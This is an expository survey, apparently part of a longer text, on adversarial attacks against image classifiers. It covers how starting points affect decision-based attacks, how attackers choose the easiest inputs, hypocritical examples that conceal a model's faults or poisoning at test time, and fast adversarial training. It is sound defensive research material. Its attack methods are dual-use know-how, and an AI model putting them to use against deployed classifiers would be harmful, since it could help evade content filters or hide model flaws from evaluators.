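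### Searching in a latent space

A mixture of two photographs looks like a double exposure. Some attacks avoid this by changing a latent code, a shorter list of numbers that a trained network called the decoder can turn back into an image. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack of this kind, Latent-HSJA, which runs HopSkipJump on the latent codes of an image generator. The decoder can't reproduce every detail of a photograph, so even the unperturbed code produces an image slightly different from the original.

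Their own attack runs CGBA's search on latent codes but adds only the resulting difference to the original photograph. If G is the decoder, z₀ the code of the base image and z the altered code, the attacker submits

x + G(z) − G(z₀).

When z = z₀, the two decoded images cancel and the result is the unchanged base image, so the search is centred on the real photograph instead of an imperfect copy. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, Khine and colleagues report perturbations one-sixth the size of those from the best existing attacks. They compared complete attacks, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point.

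Khine and colleagues also claim that taking differences can double the number of dimensions available to the search, from k to 2k. They prove that the differences between any two decoded images have at most 2k dimensions. But in an attack on a particular photograph, G(z₀) is fixed, so the possible perturbations still have at most k dimensions.

### RayS and ADBA

With an ℓ∞ budget, an attacker can simplify an untargeted search by considering only perturbations that raise or lower each input value by the same amount r, which leaves only the sign of each change to choose. This restriction loses little, because strong ℓ∞ perturbations often change every value by the maximum allowed.

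RayS (Chen and Gu, 2020) starts with all signs positive, which brightens the whole image, and uses binary search to find the smallest r that changes the label. It then flips the signs in one half of the image at a time, then in quarters, eighths and smaller blocks, and keeps a flip if the label changes at a smaller r. For an image with eight values, the first pattern it tries after the start is − − − − + + + +.

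ADBA keeps the same starting pattern and blocks but compares two flipped patterns at a time. If both cause an error at the current r, it lowers r in steps until only one still does, and keeps that one. This takes fewer queries than measuring the exact boundary distance for each pattern.

### A start based on image frequencies

Liu and colleagues replace the all-positive start with a pattern derived from the base image. Their attack, DPAttack, builds it without any queries:

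1. Separate the image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and divide each into square blocks, for example 8 by 8 pixels.
2. Apply the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG files also use. It describes each block as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, from an even tone to fine checks.
3. For each pattern, measure the standard deviation σ of its weight across all the blocks.
4. Add random noise with a mean of zero and standard deviation σ to each weight.
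5. Convert the result back into pixels, and record +1 for each value that didn't fall and −1 for each that did.

Photographs vary most in their coarse patterns, so the noise is strongest there and the signs form patches. To check whether networks are sensitive to the same patterns, Liu and colleagues added noise to one frequency at a time in 1,000 ImageNet images and compared the resulting loss with the natural variation at that frequency. For a vision transformer, the correlations were between 0.81 and 0.93 in all three channels. For ResNet-50, they were above 0.9 in the colour channels but only 0.03 for brightness. All the networks they tested were much more sensitive to brightness than to colour, so the method's premise has little support on ResNet-50 in the channel that affects it most.

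The pattern nevertheless reached ResNet-50's boundary sooner than other starts did. The table gives average distances before any further search.

| Start | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.363 | 49.4 |
| Random image from another class | 0.362 | 55.2 |
| All signs positive (ADBA) | 0.354 | 114.9 |
| Randomly coloured squares | 0.091 | 35.1 |
| Frequency-based pattern | 0.078 | 28.9 |

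The frequency-based start was 4.7 times closer than Gaussian noise in ℓ∞ distance but only 1.7 times closer in ℓ2 distance. The ℓ∞ distance depends only on the largest change, so it is lower for patterns that change every value equally than for Gaussian noise, which has a few values much larger than the rest. Even the frequency-based start exceeded, on average, the budget of 0.05 that Liu and colleagues used in their main tests.

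### The alignment theorem

Liu and colleagues also give a theorem to explain the shorter distance. Let dᵢ be the signs of the start, uᵢ the signs of the loss gradient at the base image, and n the number of values. The alignment is the average of dᵢuᵢ, which is 1 if all the signs agree and 0 if half of them do. Under certain assumptions, the theorem states that

expected alignment ≥ γ − τ > 0,

whereas a random start that is independent of the gradient has an expected alignment of 0.

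γ comes from comparing the start with an artificial gradient, made of random noise whose strength at each frequency matches the model's measured sensitivity. If two zero-mean normal variables have correlation ρ, the expected product of their signs is (2/π)arcsin ρ. A correlation of 0.2 gives 0.128, so about 56% of the signs agree. Averaging this expression over all the values gives γ. The error term τ allows for the difference between the artificial gradient and the real one.

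The theorem assumes that the noise in the starting image is positively correlated with the artificial gradient, on average across frequencies, and that τ is smaller than γ. If the boundary is also flat near the base image, the distance to it in a given direction is the shortest distance divided by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the gradient, so doubling the cosine halves the distance.

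The method for generating the starting noise does not produce the correlation with the gradient that the theorem assumes. The attacker draws the noise symmetrically around zero without knowing the gradient, so each pattern is as likely as its opposite. If one pattern matches 56% of the gradient's signs, its opposite matches 44%, so the expected alignment is zero. Choosing the right frequencies can make strong alignment more likely, but the noise is still as likely to point against the gradient as along it.

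Liu and colleagues measured higher alignment on ResNet-50 for this start than for the alternatives. That result supports the method, but the theorem can't explain it without more evidence for the assumed correlation. The full attack also generates patterns with several block sizes and keeps one that reaches the boundary at a small r, which favours better-aligned patterns. This selection takes about 15 queries per image on ordinary models and 25 on adversarially trained ones.

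### What the ablation found

DPAttack also changes the search that follows. ADBA's fixed blocks cut across the patches in the frequency-based pattern, so DPAttack groups neighbouring values with the same sign and flips each group together. To separate the effects of the two changes, Liu and colleagues tested several starting patterns with each search. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded within 500 queries. The combined start uses either the frequency-based pattern or one made from coloured squares, whichever is closer to the boundary.

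| Model and search | Gaussian noise | Random image | All positive | Frequency-based | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ADBA's search | 52.5% | 76.5% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 77.0% |
| Vision transformer, DPAttack's search | 70.5% | 76.0% | 75.5% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Adversarially trained network, ADBA's search | 16.5% | 36.5% | 45.0% | 28.5% | 37.0% |
| Adversarially trained network, DPAttack's search | 42.0% | 43.0% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 50.5% |

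With ADBA's search, the frequency-based pattern did no better than the all-positive start on the vision transformer and much worse on the adversarially trained network. With DPAttack's search, it did better on both, by 10 and 2 percentage points respectively. The quality of a start therefore depends on more than its distance to the boundary, because the search that follows must also be able to improve on that start.

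The frequency-based pattern suits adversarially trained models less well. Liu and colleagues measured sensitivity on one adversarially trained ImageNet network, and its correlation with natural variation was 0.70 for brightness but −0.17 and −0.41 for the two colour channels. In a separate test with 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of images against an adversarially trained ImageNet network, compared with 45.0% for ADBA. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 21.0% and 20.0%. Each test used 200 images, so DPAttack succeeded on seven more images than ADBA on ImageNet and two more on CIFAR-10.

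These figures are for the version that chooses the block size during the attack. A version with a fixed block size did slightly better, at 50.5% and 22.5%, but it used the size with the highest average success rate in the tests, which a real attacker would not know in advance.

Tuning the start to one model can also make the attack less successful on another. When Liu and colleagues put all the noise into the frequency ResNet-50 was most sensitive to, the success rate on ResNet-50 rose by 8.5 percentage points at 50 queries and by 5 points at 500. The same choice lowered the success rate on a vision transformer by 21 points. A label-only attacker usually doesn't know what kind of network the service uses, so a pattern based only on the image is safer.

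### Does a good start still help with a large query budget?

DPAttack's advantage over ADBA is largest when few queries are allowed. On ResNet-50, DPAttack succeeded on 55.0% of images within 50 queries, compared with 22.5% for ADBA. At 1,000 queries, the rates were 97.5% and 93.5%, and at 5,000 both attacks succeeded on every image. The gap lasted longer on a large CLIP model, which matches images with text descriptions. There, the rates were 67.5% for DPAttack and 49.5% for ADBA at 500 queries, 88.5% and 82.5% at 3,000, and 99.5% and 99.0% at 30,000. These results reflect both DPAttack's new starting point and its improved search.

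Swaminathan and Akgün provide a more direct test, because both of their versions finish with CGBA-H. The table gives median ℓ2 distances for 1,000 image pairs per model, first for CGBA-H alone and then for CGBA-H after TEA.

| Model | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 58.8 / 41.1 | 22.8 / 18.3 | 4.19 / 4.01 |
| ResNet-101 | 55.8 / 40.1 | 22.5 / 18.9 | 4.51 / 4.56 |
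| VGG16 | 56.4 / 41.6 | 19.8 / 16.1 | 3.99 / 3.82 |
| Vision transformer | 49.4 / 38.5 | 18.6 / 18.5 | 4.64 / 4.96 |

At 1,000 queries, starting with TEA reduced the distance by 22% to 30%. By 20,000 queries, the versions with and without TEA were within 0.2 of each other on three models, and the version without TEA was slightly ahead on two of the four. AHA, which also began from the unmodified photograph, had caught up with the TEA version on both ResNets by 5,000 queries.

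The HopSkipJump results in the same study are poor evidence of how much a starting point helps. Swaminathan and Akgün report a median distance of 79.6 on ResNet-50 after 20,000 queries, while Reza and colleagues report 7.99. Their medians for CGBA-H are close, at 4.19 and 4.03, so the difference probably comes from how HopSkipJump was set up.

Diehl and colleagues' pasted patches kept a clearer advantage, with a success rate of 90% against 80% after 15,000 queries. Their attack was slower, and the patches also reduced the number of pixels it had to change. A good starting point can still matter after many thousands of queries if the attack needs most of its queries to get close to the base image.

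An attacker who pays for each query and stops within a fixed distance of the base image benefits from a good start, even if a plain start would eventually do as well. A good start may make little difference, or even do harm, for an evaluator who always uses 20,000 queries and records the smallest perturbation. Swaminathan and Akgün note that CGBA-H doesn't explore again once it enters a narrow region, so the start can determine which region it refines. A start that makes fast early progress could lead to a region whose closest point is farther from the base image than another region's. The vision transformer's result is consistent with this, but the difference is small and could also be due to chance.

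## Which benign inputs are easiest to attack?

The attacks described so far start from a base input that someone else has picked. An attacker who has a thousand photographs and needs any one of them to fool the classifier can look for the one that is easiest to attack.

### Margin and minimum distortion

The margin of an unaltered input is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the wrong classes. It is negative if the classifier already misclassifies the input. The minimum distortion is the size, in a stated norm, of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong. An image with an ℓ∞ minimum distortion of 5/255 has an adversarial example within a budget of 8/255 but none within 4/255.

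For a linear two-class model, the two measures rank inputs in the same order. The input in the earlier linear example had a score of 0.2 and a minimum distortion of 0.05. An input with a score of 0.4 would need a distortion of at least 0.1.

The order can differ in a neural network, because the correct class's lead may shrink faster around one image than around another. The runner-up may also be the wrong class to aim for, as in the earlier three-class example.

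An attacker who can see the scores gets the margin from a single query. The minimum distortion is much harder to find. Any successful attack gives an upper limit on it, and a proof that a smaller ball around the input contains no adversarial example gives a lower limit. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best lower limit from earlier approximate methods was less than half the true ℓ∞ value. Their exact method finds the true value, but its running time is hard to predict. At a budget of 0.1, it took an average of 3.5 seconds per image on one network and 136 seconds on another with the same architecture.

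### Which inputs PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues applied the exact method to four MNIST networks with the same architecture, each trained and tested at a different budget. The first three columns of percentages below are shares of the whole test set. The last column gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed, counting only images that the network classified correctly without an attack.

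| Budget | Wrong with no attack | Wrong under PGD | Wrong in the worst case | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At a budget of 0.4, more than half of the possible errors occurred without an attack. PGD failed to cause an error in more than two in five of the remaining images.

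PGD's success rate fell sharply as the minimum distortion approached the budget, as expected from the basin argument. But at the same minimum distortion, PGD succeeded more often on networks trained for smaller budgets, as long as that distortion was well below the budget. Those networks differed in both their weights and the size of the box, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause.

### Inputs for which the start makes no difference

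*Improving Adversarial Attacks on Decision Tree Ensembles* (Pigmans, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, measured the effect of the starting point separately for each input. Pigmans attacked gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees of yes-or-no questions, with the Leaf Tuple attack, which uses full knowledge of the model. The trees' thresholds divide the input space into cells. The attack starts at a random point around the input and moves between neighbouring cells to find an adversarial example closer to the input.

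The experiment used the first 100 test inputs from each of nine datasets, except those the model already misclassified. The attack ran from 1,000 random starts on each remaining input, and an exact solver computed the true minimum distortion for comparison.

Every dataset contained some inputs for which all the starts led to the minimum. On a breast cancer dataset, with a model of only four trees, this was true of most inputs, and no input needed more than 50 starts on average. On MNIST, with 400 trees, for most inputs none of the 1,000 starts reached the minimum. The starts still differed in quality. For one digit, the worst result was about 0.8 further away than the best, on a scale from 0 to 1.

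These results measure how reliably the attack finds the nearest adversarial example, not how near that example is. An input can have a large minimum distortion that the attack finds from every starting point. The results also come from tree models, which have no gradient to follow, so the proportions may not carry over to neural networks.

Pigmans points out that an attacker who could predict which inputs are easy to attack could save the extra starts for the others. His attempts to choose better starts had little success. Changing the random distribution improved results by 5% to 7% on parts of some datasets, but the gains did not carry over to the remaining inputs. Reusing starts that had worked on earlier inputs matched or slightly beat random ones, but only when he allowed more starts.

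### What an average hides

Suppose two models classify the same five inputs. The table gives hypothetical minimum ℓ∞ distortions, in levels out of 255. A zero means the model already gets the input wrong.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 30 |
| Second model | 0 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |

With a budget of eight levels, both models have a robust accuracy of 40%, since only inputs 4 and 5 are safe. An attacker who receives one of the four correctly classified inputs at random has a 50% chance of success against either model. An attacker who can choose the input needs two levels against the first model but seven against the second.

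Which model is more robust depends on the perturbation budget. At five levels, robust accuracy is 60% for the first model and 80% for the second, while at ten levels it is 20% and 0%. The first model has the higher average minimum distortion, 9.6 levels against 6.4, because input 5 is so hard to attack, but this doesn't help a defender whose attacker will use input 2.

A weak attack distorts the comparison further. If the attack missed every input at seven levels, the evaluator would measure a robust accuracy of 60% for the first model and 80% for the second at a budget of eight. A plot of robust accuracy against the budget, made with a strong attack, shows most of the information missing from the single figure.

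### Receiving an input or choosing one

Whether the average or the easiest input matters depends on the attacker's situation. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* distinguishes attackers by what they may submit:

- Some must work with a given input. A person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to show that match, but can crop it or add a border, since the viewers will put up with visible changes.
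- Some may submit anything with the required content. A spammer needs an advertisement to get through, and someone trying to post objectionable images on a social network may be satisfied with any such image.
- Some need only avoid suspicion. If a group of banned people wants to get any one of its members past a face-recognition camera, it can send whichever member is easiest to disguise.
- Some face no restriction on the input, such as a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with a fake face.

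In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real case in which an attacker had to make undetectable changes. They recommend that a defence against objectionable images assume the attacker can start from any such image.

Even an attacker who chooses blindly gains a lot from having several inputs to try. If a model has a robust accuracy of 90% and the attacker draws images at random, the chance that at least one of ten works is 65%, and with 50 images it is 99.5%. (Poisoners also choose their base images, a matter for a later section.)

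Some attacks have no base input. Spammers have designed images from scratch to carry their text past a filter, so minimum distortion is undefined for them. Other attackers may start from a benign input but ignore the distortion budget. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attacks within its ℓ∞ budget. When they changed only the background pixels around each digit, with no limit on the size of the change, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the network, and needed a median of six queries and no knowledge of the model.

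### Ranking the base inputs

An attacker who pays for each query would like to know in advance which inputs will take few queries to attack. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) shows how to estimate this with substitute models. It assumes the attacker can read the target's class scores and has several networks trained for the same task.

For each base input, the attacker runs 100 steps of PGD against the substitutes together and submits the result to the target. If it fools the target, the attack on that input has used only one query. Otherwise, the attacker starts a score-based attack from the failed example, still measuring the perturbation budget from the original image.

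On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this new starting point reduced the average number of queries that AutoZOOM, an attack that estimates the gradient from scores, needed for a targeted adversarial example from 1,203 to 276. Part of the reduction came from examples that worked at once, but on the other images the average still fell from 2,143 queries to 781. On ImageNet, where only 3.4% of the examples worked at once, the overall average fell from 44,354 queries to 30,089.

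The substitutes have to resemble the target. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, examples made on ordinary substitutes reduced the number of queries AutoZOOM needed by only 4%, and for 269 of 1,000 images they were worse starting points than the clean image. Adversarially trained substitutes raised the reduction to 20.5%, but against the ordinary network they lowered it from 77% to 36%. Suya and colleagues tried all 31 combinations of five substitutes and found none whose examples often transferred to both kinds of target.

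Costs also varied greatly between images. With NES, another score-based attack, the cheapest tenth of the ImageNet images that needed a search took 1,522 queries each on average, while the average over all the images was 14,828. Suya and colleagues looked for the cheap ones in two phases:

1. Before making any queries, put the images whose examples fool the most substitutes first, and order images with equal counts by how few PGD steps they took. Submit one example per image in that order.
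2. For the images that remain, use the scores from that single query to compute how far the example is from success, and attack the closest first.

For an untargeted attack, the measure in the second phase is the altered image's margin, which is the logarithm of the correct class's probability minus the logarithm of the highest wrong-class probability. An image with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 has a margin of 0.69, and one with 0.9 and 0.05 has a margin of 2.89, so the attacker tries the first image sooner.

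The table gives the average number of queries against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with 1,000 images to choose from and ordinary substitutes. The ideal order assumes the attacker knows in advance how many queries each image will take.

| Adversarial examples wanted | Ideal order | Two-phase ranking | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 24,054 |
| 20 | 20 | 54 | 49,372 |
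| 50 | 50 | 218 | 125,327 |
| 100 | 108 | 826 | 251,917 |

Most of the reduction in queries in the first row comes from skipping the searches, not from the ranking. The random-order attacker runs a full search on each image, using up to 4,000 queries, before moving to the next. Submitting one example per image in random order, without searching, produced ten successes in about 101 queries. Ranking lowered this to 20.

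The ranking mattered more once the easy transfers had run out. Finding ten more adversarial examples took 26,336 queries when the attacker tried images in random order, 3,465 when it ranked them by PGD steps on the substitутes, and 1,248 when it ranked them by the target's scores.

The margin at the clean image was a much less reliable guide to which images are easy to attack. When Suya and colleagues ranked clean ImageNet images by the target's scores and attacked them without substitutes, the first success took an average of 32,490 queries, compared with 22,178 when the images were attacked in random order. They suspect that ImageNet networks overfit to natural images, which would make scores on those images poor predictors of how many queries an attack needs.

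### Inputs that are already wrong

An input that the model already misclassifies needs no distortion, so an attacker who can choose the input can submit it unchanged. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. In their example, people used ordinary photographs of things like a granola bar and a traffic cone to fool a phone app that detects hot dogs.

If an attacker submits random test images, the average number of attempts needed to cause an error is one divided by the error rate. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.3%, so it would fail after about eight attempts. An ordinary network with 94.4% accuracy would fail after about 18. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this attack easier.

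Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees with part of this argument in the same paper. He argues that the number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. A designer would then have to estimate how often attackers will be present and weigh the two kinds of accuracy accordingly.

Evaluations also differ in how they count these inputs. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) survey 164 attacks on models whose workings the attacker cannot see. They observe that evaluations of these attacks use only inputs the model labels correctly. They also mention a definition under which an attack succeeds if it changes the model's prediction, which would count changing a misclassified input's prediction to the correct class as a success.

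Robust accuracy here counts inputs misclassified before the attack as errors, while an attack's success rate usually excludes them, so the two can rank models in opposite orders. Tjeng and colleagues examined a CIFAR-10 network that misclassified 72.9% of the clean images. At a budget of 8/255, its worst-case error was between 77.3% and 77.6%, so a perfect attack would succeed on only 16% to 17% of the correctly classified images. Against the network of Mądry and colleagues, 20-step PGD succeeded on about 48% of the correctly classified images. The first network looks far safer by success rate, but its robust accuracy is about 22.5%, compared with 45.8% for the second. Reporting clean accuracy and robust accuracy over the same full test set avoids this confusion.

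An attacker can also perturb a misclassified input so that the model classifies it correctly. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) calls these inputs hypocritical examples and creates them using targeted PGD with the correct class as the target. They are dangerous when a model is tested before deployment, because an attacker who alters the test images can hide the model's faults.

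Tao and colleagues altered test images within a budget of 8/255, which raised the measured accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 94.4% to 100%. The accuracy of a network trained on mostly random labels rose from 9.8% to 100%, and that of a small untrained network rose from 8.6% to 99.6%. Altered test data could also conceal poisoning, which a drop in test accuracy would normally reveal. A network trained on poisoned images scored 12.2% on clean test images and 99.5% on altered ones.

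Adversarial training reduced the risk, but it remained substantial. On adversarially trained networks, Tao and colleagues succeeded much more often at correcting a misclassified image than at pushing a correctly classified one into a chosen wrong class. This may be because the correct class is often a close runner-up when a network makes a mistake, whereas a chosen wrong class may be far behind.

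## How does the starting point affect adversarial training?

Adversarial training runs an attack inside the training loop. The defender looks for the weights θ that

minimise, over θ, the average over training images of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

For each batch of images, the defender attacks the current network to approximate the inner maximum, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

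Finding the inner maximum takes most of the computing time. Seven steps of PGD need seven gradients and the weight update needs one more, so training takes about eight times as many gradient computations as ordinary training. A one-step attack such as FGSM takes only twice as many. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports 105 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training set) for seven-step PGD on CIFAR-10 and 25 seconds for a one-step attack, close to the expected ratio of four. But a one-step attack has no later steps to correct a poor starting point.

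### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training often works for many epochs and then fails within one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 network this way with a zero start and a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting. Unlike ordinary overfitting, which hurts accuracy on new images, it reduces accuracy under PGD to zero even on the training images, because the network has overfitted to FGSM.

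A one-pixel example shows how a curved loss allows this. The perturbation δ runs from −1 to 1 in units of the budget. A two-class classifier is wrong when its loss exceeds 0.69. Suppose the loss rises slowly from 0.05 at δ = −1 to 0.1 at 0, climbs to 0.9 at 0.5 and falls back to 0.1 at 1. The gradient at zero is positive, so FGSM jumps to δ = 1, where the prediction is still correct. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches the peak on its second step and changes the prediction.

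Training can create such a peak because it lowers the loss only at the points the attack supplies. The loss under FGSM is low whether training flattens the loss across the whole box or lowers it at the far end and leaves a peak in between. Once the peak exists, FGSM supplies harmless images, so later weight updates do little to remove it. *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) found that during training, FGSM without a random start eventually lowered the loss, so the attacked images were easier to classify than the clean ones.

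Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the curvature using gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at a clean image and the gradient at a random point in its box. The alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch of the collapse. They also reproduced the failure in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter became an edge detector that amplifies small random noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the failure to particular filters in deep networks.

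### A random step before FGSM

Tramèr and colleagues added a random step before FGSM. It moves every value up or down by part of the budget ε, typically half, and the gradient step uses the rest. With an even split, each value ends up changed by −ε, 0 or ε. Networks trained on these examples still failed against PGD.

Wong and colleagues instead drew each value of the initial perturbation uniformly between −ε and ε, took a full FGSM step and clipped the result to the budget. They compared the two methods on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, using ten random seeds for each. The earlier method averaged 34.6% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points, while theirs averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point. Changing only the earlier method's start to uniform noise raised its average to 72.9%, while changing only its step size lowered the average to 26.5%.

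The next table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, tested with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts.

| Initial perturbation in training | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 0.00% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 42.37% |
| Uniform random | 8/255 | 44.01% |
| Uniform random | 10/255 | 46.06% |
| Uniform random | 16/255 | 0.00% |

The previous batch contains different images, so its perturbations have no particular connection to the current images. Wong and colleagues concluded that starting from a nonzero perturbation matters more than the exact starting point.

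The one-pixel example suggests why the last row fails. With a step of 1.25 budgets, about 13% of uniform starts land close enough to the peak to change the label, so training sometimes includes points near the peak. With a step of two budgets, every start ends at −1 or 1 after clipping, so training never includes those points.

Wong and colleagues say their method is just as effective as PGD training. Their 46.06% is slightly higher than the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues reported for a network trained with seven-step PGD, but the two results come from different networks tested with different attacks. When Wong and colleagues trained their own network with seven-step PGD instead, using their faster training schedule, it reached 50.69%.

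### Where a random start stops working

Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the training at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. FGSM starting from zero perturbation worked up to 6/255, and FGSM with a uniform random start and a step of 1.25ε worked up to 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy was 0%. Stopping training before the collapse preserved some robustness. At 16/255, a network trained with random-start FGSM and stopped early reached 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training.

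The failure also depends on how long training lasts. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained for 110 epochs at 8/255, compared with 30 in Wong and colleagues' table. Training collapsed at epoch 20 when attacks started from zero and at epoch 74 when they started from a random point, so the random start only delayed the collapse.

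Some runs fail even when the settings are the same. Chen and colleagues trained ten networks with random-start FGSM at 8/255. The best reached 46.30% robust accuracy, but the average was 42.11%, which they attribute to many failed runs. Even the failed runs must have kept some robustness, because a single run at zero would have held the average below 41.7% even if the other nine had matched the best.

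Results on ImageNet conflict. At a budget of 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random-start training collapsed after three epochs while training from zero did not. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) found the reverse: final robust accuracy was 0.08% from zero and 16.49% from a random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their runs with different seeds because of the computation required, so chance may explain the disagreement.

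### Competing explanations

Wong and colleagues suggest that a random start helps by making the training examples more varied. FGSM from zero produces only perturbations at the corners of the box, so the network may learn to resist only those. In support of this, PGD perturbations against collapsed networks tended to lie further inside the box than those against robust ones.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with ten-step PGD and moving each finished perturbation to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. A network can therefore become robust by training only on corner perturbations, provided the attack chooses the corners well.

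Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation. Part of the gradient step often cancels the random part, and clipping removes more. For a step α of up to 2ε, the root-mean-square change per value is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

A linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances, so a single gradient should work better for a smaller perturbation. With a budget of eight levels and a step of ten, FGSM from a random start changes values by 7.1 levels (root mean square), while FGSM from zero changes every value by eight. With a step of sixteen, the change from a random start also rises to eight, and the benefit disappears.

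To test this, they removed the randomness and shortened the FGSM step to 7/255. Robust accuracy with early stopping was 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start and well above the 36.35% from a full step of 8/255. The drawback of a shorter step is that the network trains only on examples from a smaller box than the one in which it has to withstand attacks.

Chen and colleagues describe a random start as a form of smoothing. Averaging the loss over random points around the image would give a smoother function, on which an optimiser can safely take longer steps. The gradient at a single random point is a noisy estimate of that function's gradient. They regard the shorter perturbation as a special case, since a nearly linear loss is also smooth.

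*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a fourth explanation, that a random start helps training recover when a collapse begins. In an experiment in the paper, training used FGSM from zero and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse occurred. The network collapsed and recovered several times but ended with some robustness, so training can succeed without a random start.

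Shortening the perturbation prevents some collapses, but the next method avoids them with longer perturbations, so length alone can't explain the collapses. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) still describes the mechanism as inadequately explained.

### Noise without clipping

Clipping applies one budget to the random start and the gradient step combined, so the random start can reduce the effect of the step. Suppose the budget is eight levels, the random start has raised a pixel by seven, and the gradient points upwards. A step of eight would bring the total change to fifteen, but clipping cuts it to eight, so the gradient step adds only one level.

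De Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as a change to the training image, not as part of the attack. Their method, N-FGSM, adds uniform noise of up to 2ε to each pixel value, takes a full FGSM step of ε from the noisy image, and doesn't clip the result to within ε of the original image. With ε set to eight levels, the root-mean-square change per value is about twelve levels if the noise is unrelated to the gradient's signs.

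At a perturbation budget of 10/255, where the clipped random start had failed completely, N-FGSM gave a robust accuracy of 41.56%. Longer gradient steps without noise still led to collapse, and noise without a gradient step gave no significant robustness against larger attacks. The step size also had to be in proportion to the noise. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% robust accuracy at 8/255, while a step of 1.5ε gave zero.

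The default noise level worked in most tests, but de Jorge and colleagues had to raise the noise to 4ε for a larger CIFAR-10 network at 16/255. N-FGSM also remained less robust than ten-step PGD training, and the gap grew with the budget. The starting point hardly mattered at small budgets. On ImageNet at 2/255, FGSM from zero reached 38.21% and N-FGSM reached 38.07%.

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) developed a similar method in a different way in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*. They started with a penalty that keeps gradients aligned, removed its parts one by one, and found that adding noise to the image was enough.

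### Starts carried over from earlier epochs

Jia and colleagues observed that two-step PGD did not collapse in their 110 epochs of training, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion, as well as de Jorge and colleagues, found that it did at larger perturbation budgets. The second step of two-step PGD is an FGSM step from a point that the first step has already made adversarial, but the first step requires an extra gradient computation. To avoid that computation, Jia and colleagues started from perturbations stored earlier in training.

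They tried three sources for the starting point: the previous batch, the same image in the previous epoch, and a running record of the same image's gradients over all earlier epochs. In the third version, each epoch multiplies the old record by 0.3 and adds the signs of the new gradient. The stored start then moves one step in the direction of the record's signs.

They combined these starts with a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss that penalises the squared difference between the network's outputs at the stored start and at the finished adversarial example. The table separates the effects of the starts and the regulariser, giving robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

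| Initial perturbation | Without the regulariser | With the regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0.00% | 46.80% |
| From the previous batch | 42.08% | 47.17% |
| From the previous epoch | 42.84% | 46.83% |
| From all earlier epochs | 43.26% | 49.00% |

The stored starts prevented the collapse without the regulariser. When the regulariser was added, the random start no longer collapsed either, and the first two stored starts improved on it by less than half a percentage point. The third improved on it by 2.2 points but had lower clean accuracy (81.72% compared with 84.41%), so some of the gain may reflect a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

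The complete method took 73 minutes to train, compared with 265 minutes for PGD training, which reached 48.93%. Storing a perturbation for every image takes a lot of memory, so on ImageNet Jia and colleagues used only perturbations from the previous batch. At 8/255, this gave 14.33% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with zero for a random start.

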